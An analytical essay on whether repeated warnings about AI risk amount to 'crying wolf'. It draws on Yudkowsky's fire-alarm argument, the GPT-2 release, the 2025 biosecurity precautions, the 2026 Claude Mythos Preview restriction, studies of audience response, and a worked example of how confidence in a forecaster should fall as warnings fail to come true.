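Waiting for clear evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it won't. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

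Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. If each student in these groups had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

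Yudkowsky argues that people check whether others look worried while trying to look calm themselves. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that the others have too. He could not remember a fire alarm that had involved a real fire, but he says people still leave the building because they know they won't look foolish. A reader of the essay suggested another reason, that schools drill children to leave.

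Yudkowsky expected every sign of AGI to be open to dispute, so there would never be a moment when everyone knew it was time to act. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he helped build the first working aeroplane two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran one three years later.

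Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people had proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. AI has now done all of these, and none produced wide agreement that AGI was imminent.

Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were wrong, so they don't show how often experts make such mistakes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that some people who said "fifty years" were right. The argument is also mainly for starting research early, which researchers can do without repeatedly warning the public, although they may need public support if the remedy is a law.

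The researcher Katja Grace defends frequent warnings more directly in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?*. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a needless alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Grace worries that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they think they have only one chance to raise the alarm.

### The case for warning sparingly

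Grace's calculation is also used to set the threshold on a heart monitor, and it has the same weakness in both cases, which is that somebody else has to respond. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the shepherd's neighbours have less to lose. Suppose a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours, who have to run up the hill and don't own the sheep. Then the shepherd should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 in 101, but the neighbours should come only when it is above 1 in 11.

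If most of a shepherd's shouts are for a 2% or 3% chance of a wolf, the neighbours have good reason to stay at home. They will also stay at home when he is almost sure, because his shouts sound the same either way. Warnings about AI have a similar problem. A researcher who calls for a pause in development bears little of its cost, which falls on companies, their customers and governments.

Listeners may also imagine a bigger danger than the speaker meant. The parable *Should we cry "wolf"?* describes a wolf the size of a chihuahua. Villagers who hear "wolf" expect a large one, so they may conclude that the shepherd lied, even though the warning was true.

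### GPT-2 in 2019

Something like this happened to OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a version about 8% of the full size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment" and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

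The press coverage was much less cautious. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, described a flurry of articles on how AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cited the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse." The EFF blamed OpenAI for showing the full model to journalists while giving other researchers only a list of general risks, which they had no good way to check.

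OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By then it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version.

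It is fair to call the headlines a false alarm, but not OpenAI's announcement. The company warned that people could misuse the model, and its partners confirmed this. OpenAI had no strong evidence of misuse in the first nine months. The delay probably did little to prevent misuse, since the August version wrote almost as convincingly and other groups had already built their own.

### The precautions of 2025

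In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's policy required them unless it could establish that a model was far enough below a set level of danger. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if it found that the model did not.

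OpenAI took a similar step in July with an agent that could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent system card* classes the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without strong safeguards. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting before it was certain.

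A trial that summer tested roughly what the companies were worried about. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

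So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values still included no benefit. The advantage was much larger on computer-based biology problems. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

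Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and lab notebooks. In one task, only 29 of the 77 participants with access to models had chosen materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models' advice was often wrong, but 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Those who took precautions may therefore have acted early rather than misjudged the danger.

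The announcements are hard to call false alarms, because both companies wrote that they could not rule the danger out, which is true whenever the uncertainty is real. But they were nonactionable alarms for ordinary readers, who were given nothing to do. There were also several of them, and OpenAI announced the same precaution for GPT-5 in almost the same words.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

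The warning about Claude Mythos Preview was more specific. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available.

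Some critics saw this as marketing. The investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily (2026) pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had run research at OpenAI at the time of GPT-2, and accused him of turning such announcements into "a recurring product launch strategy". But the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary, noting that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, credited the company with restraint but was more concerned that nothing obliged its competitors to do the same.

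A company loses money by withholding a product from most customers, so withholding it is some evidence that the company believes its own warning. This is weaker evidence that the warning is correct, and scarcity can also attract attention. The software flaws are better evidence because the companies that own the software can check them.

In October Anthropic (2026) opened a wider programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. This does not show that the April warning was false, since the company had asked for time to prepare and still screens applicants. Of the three cases, this one looks least like a false alarm, because the model had already demonstrated the ability that Anthropic described as dangerous. It is much less certain how much damage an open release would have done.

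### How audiences respond

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested some people's worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. Participants remained highly concerned about present harms even after reading dramatic warnings. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

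The experiments are good evidence against one possible harm of dramatic warnings, but they were not designed to test whether people tire of them. To test that, researchers would need to give the same people a series of warnings and measure what they do after each one, since someone can stay worried about AI without doing anything about it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilization. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Unlike fatigue, these obstacles would weaken the first warning as much as later ones. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

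Repeated opinion surveys can show whether concern is rising or falling, but not why. If AI becomes more capable every year, people may grow more worried because of what they see it do, even as each new warning affects them less. Concern could also fall for reasons other than repeated warnings, since people who use AI every day without trouble may come to think it is safe.

Commentators reacted very differently to the warnings of autumn 2026. Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, argued that people whose leaders constantly lie to them lose the ability to recognise the truth. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, pointed out that a warning about a product's power can also advertise the product. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compared the 10% estimate with earlier predictions of doom,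 such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 forecast that nuclear war was unavoidable. But the columnist Thomas Friedman thought more alarm was needed, as the title of *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026) makes clear.

These writers show that the accusation of crying wolf is common, but not that the public agrees with it. Hendershott and Serazio also question the speakers' honesty or motives, which is a different complaint from saying their predictions were wrong. A company with an excellent record of prediction could still lose trust if people thought it was trying to sell them something.

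The political response is just as hard to interpret. Laws usually take longer to pass than the few months since September, and politicians also react to elections, foreign rivals and new AI products. A government that did nothing might have stopped listening, or it might have believed the warning but decided that acting would cost too much.

### Where the comparison with alarms breaks down

A nurse finds out within minutes whether an alarm was false, but warnings about AI often have no date, so no one can ever count them as wrong. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, also notes that a cyberattack, the collapse of an institution and human extinction are different events, and that evidence for a cyberattack does not establish the probability of extinction.

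Even a clear forecast is hard to judge if its probability is low. Suppose a speaker warns of several unrelated dangers and gives each a 10% chance, while a sceptic thinks none of them can happen. A listener trusts both equally at first, then sees none of the dangers occur.

| Warnings that came to nothing | Chance of this if the 10% estimates are right | Listener's confidence that the speaker is right |
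|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 47% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% |
| 30 | 4% | 4% |

After one such warning comes to nothing, the listener's confidence should fall only from 50% to 47%, but after 30 it should be almost gone. It is therefore unreasonable to dismiss someone for a single failed warning or to excuse them indefinitely. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. If the risk is the same each year, the first year has a 99% chance of passing safely even if Hubinger is right, so a safe first year would be almost no evidence against the estimate.

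Warnings of extinction raise a further problem because nobody would be left to record that one had been correct. Anyone who looks back on such warnings will find that none of them came true, however large the danger was. This weakens Mueller's comparison for extinction, though less so for nuclear war, which some people would probably have survived.

People can also make a warning look false by heeding it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years repairing them, 1 January 2000 passed without a disaster, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. But there would have been no disaster if the repairs had succeeded or if the problem had been minor. To tell which explanation was right, researchers would have to compare repaired systems with similar ones that nobody had repaired.

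If software companies fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found before attackers discover them, there will be no attacks to show that the warning was justified. The number and severity of the flaws would then be a fairer test of the warning.

Each hospital monitor also has its own track record, whereas the public hears warnings about AI from companies, former employees, academics and campaigners, and may not keep their records separate. Jones, for example, cites Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years as one reason to doubt warnings about AI, although that was a promise rather than a warning and came from someone else. If 20 speakers each raise one false alarm every five years, the public hears four a year, even though each speaker has been fairly careful.

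Speakers have a reason to exaggerate, because whoever gives the most dramatic warning gets the attention, while all of them lose credibility if it proves wrong. A careful speaker can't solve the problem by staying quiet, because the others will keep talking.

### What may carry over

Some methods from other fields may still help. These are inferences from research on other kinds of alarm, not findings about AI warnings.

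Engineers at a chemical plant keep an alarm only if they can name the action it requires. A warning about AI could meet the same test by stating who should do what, and by when. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic asked a defined group of companies to find and fix flaws in their software. The list of possible misuses OpenAI published in 2019 gave most readers nothing to do. A warning meant for regulators might work better if it went to them with a specific request rather than to everyone as a general cause for worry.

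Giving probabilities and dates would help listeners who have more or less to lose than the speaker. If the shepherd shouted the chance of a wolf, the neighbours could stay at home at 3% and come at 50%. In an experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, stated probabilities mattered more than past false alarms. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past storms, but a figure of 10% for human extinction is a personal judgement, so the speaker should explain the reasons for it and what evidence would change it.

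Companies and governments can also agree in advance how to respond to each level of danger. This partly answers Yudkowsky's problem, because people who have already agreed on a response don't have to wait until the danger is obvious to everyone. Anthropic's policy worked this way in 2025, when uncertainty about a model was enough to require stronger protections. The weakness is that Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and could change either. The assigned danger levels can also rise over time, as alarm priorities do in chemical plants, so there should be a way to lower them.

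Grace suggests collecting and scoring the predictions of people and movements. Such a record should include dangers that nobody warned about, and cases where people acted on a warning and may have prevented the harm. It should also cover reassurances, which people rarely check. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one predicted that no system would score 80–90% on the Winograd schemas, a test of whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The prediction seems to have held, since GPT-2 set a record of 71% in February 2019.
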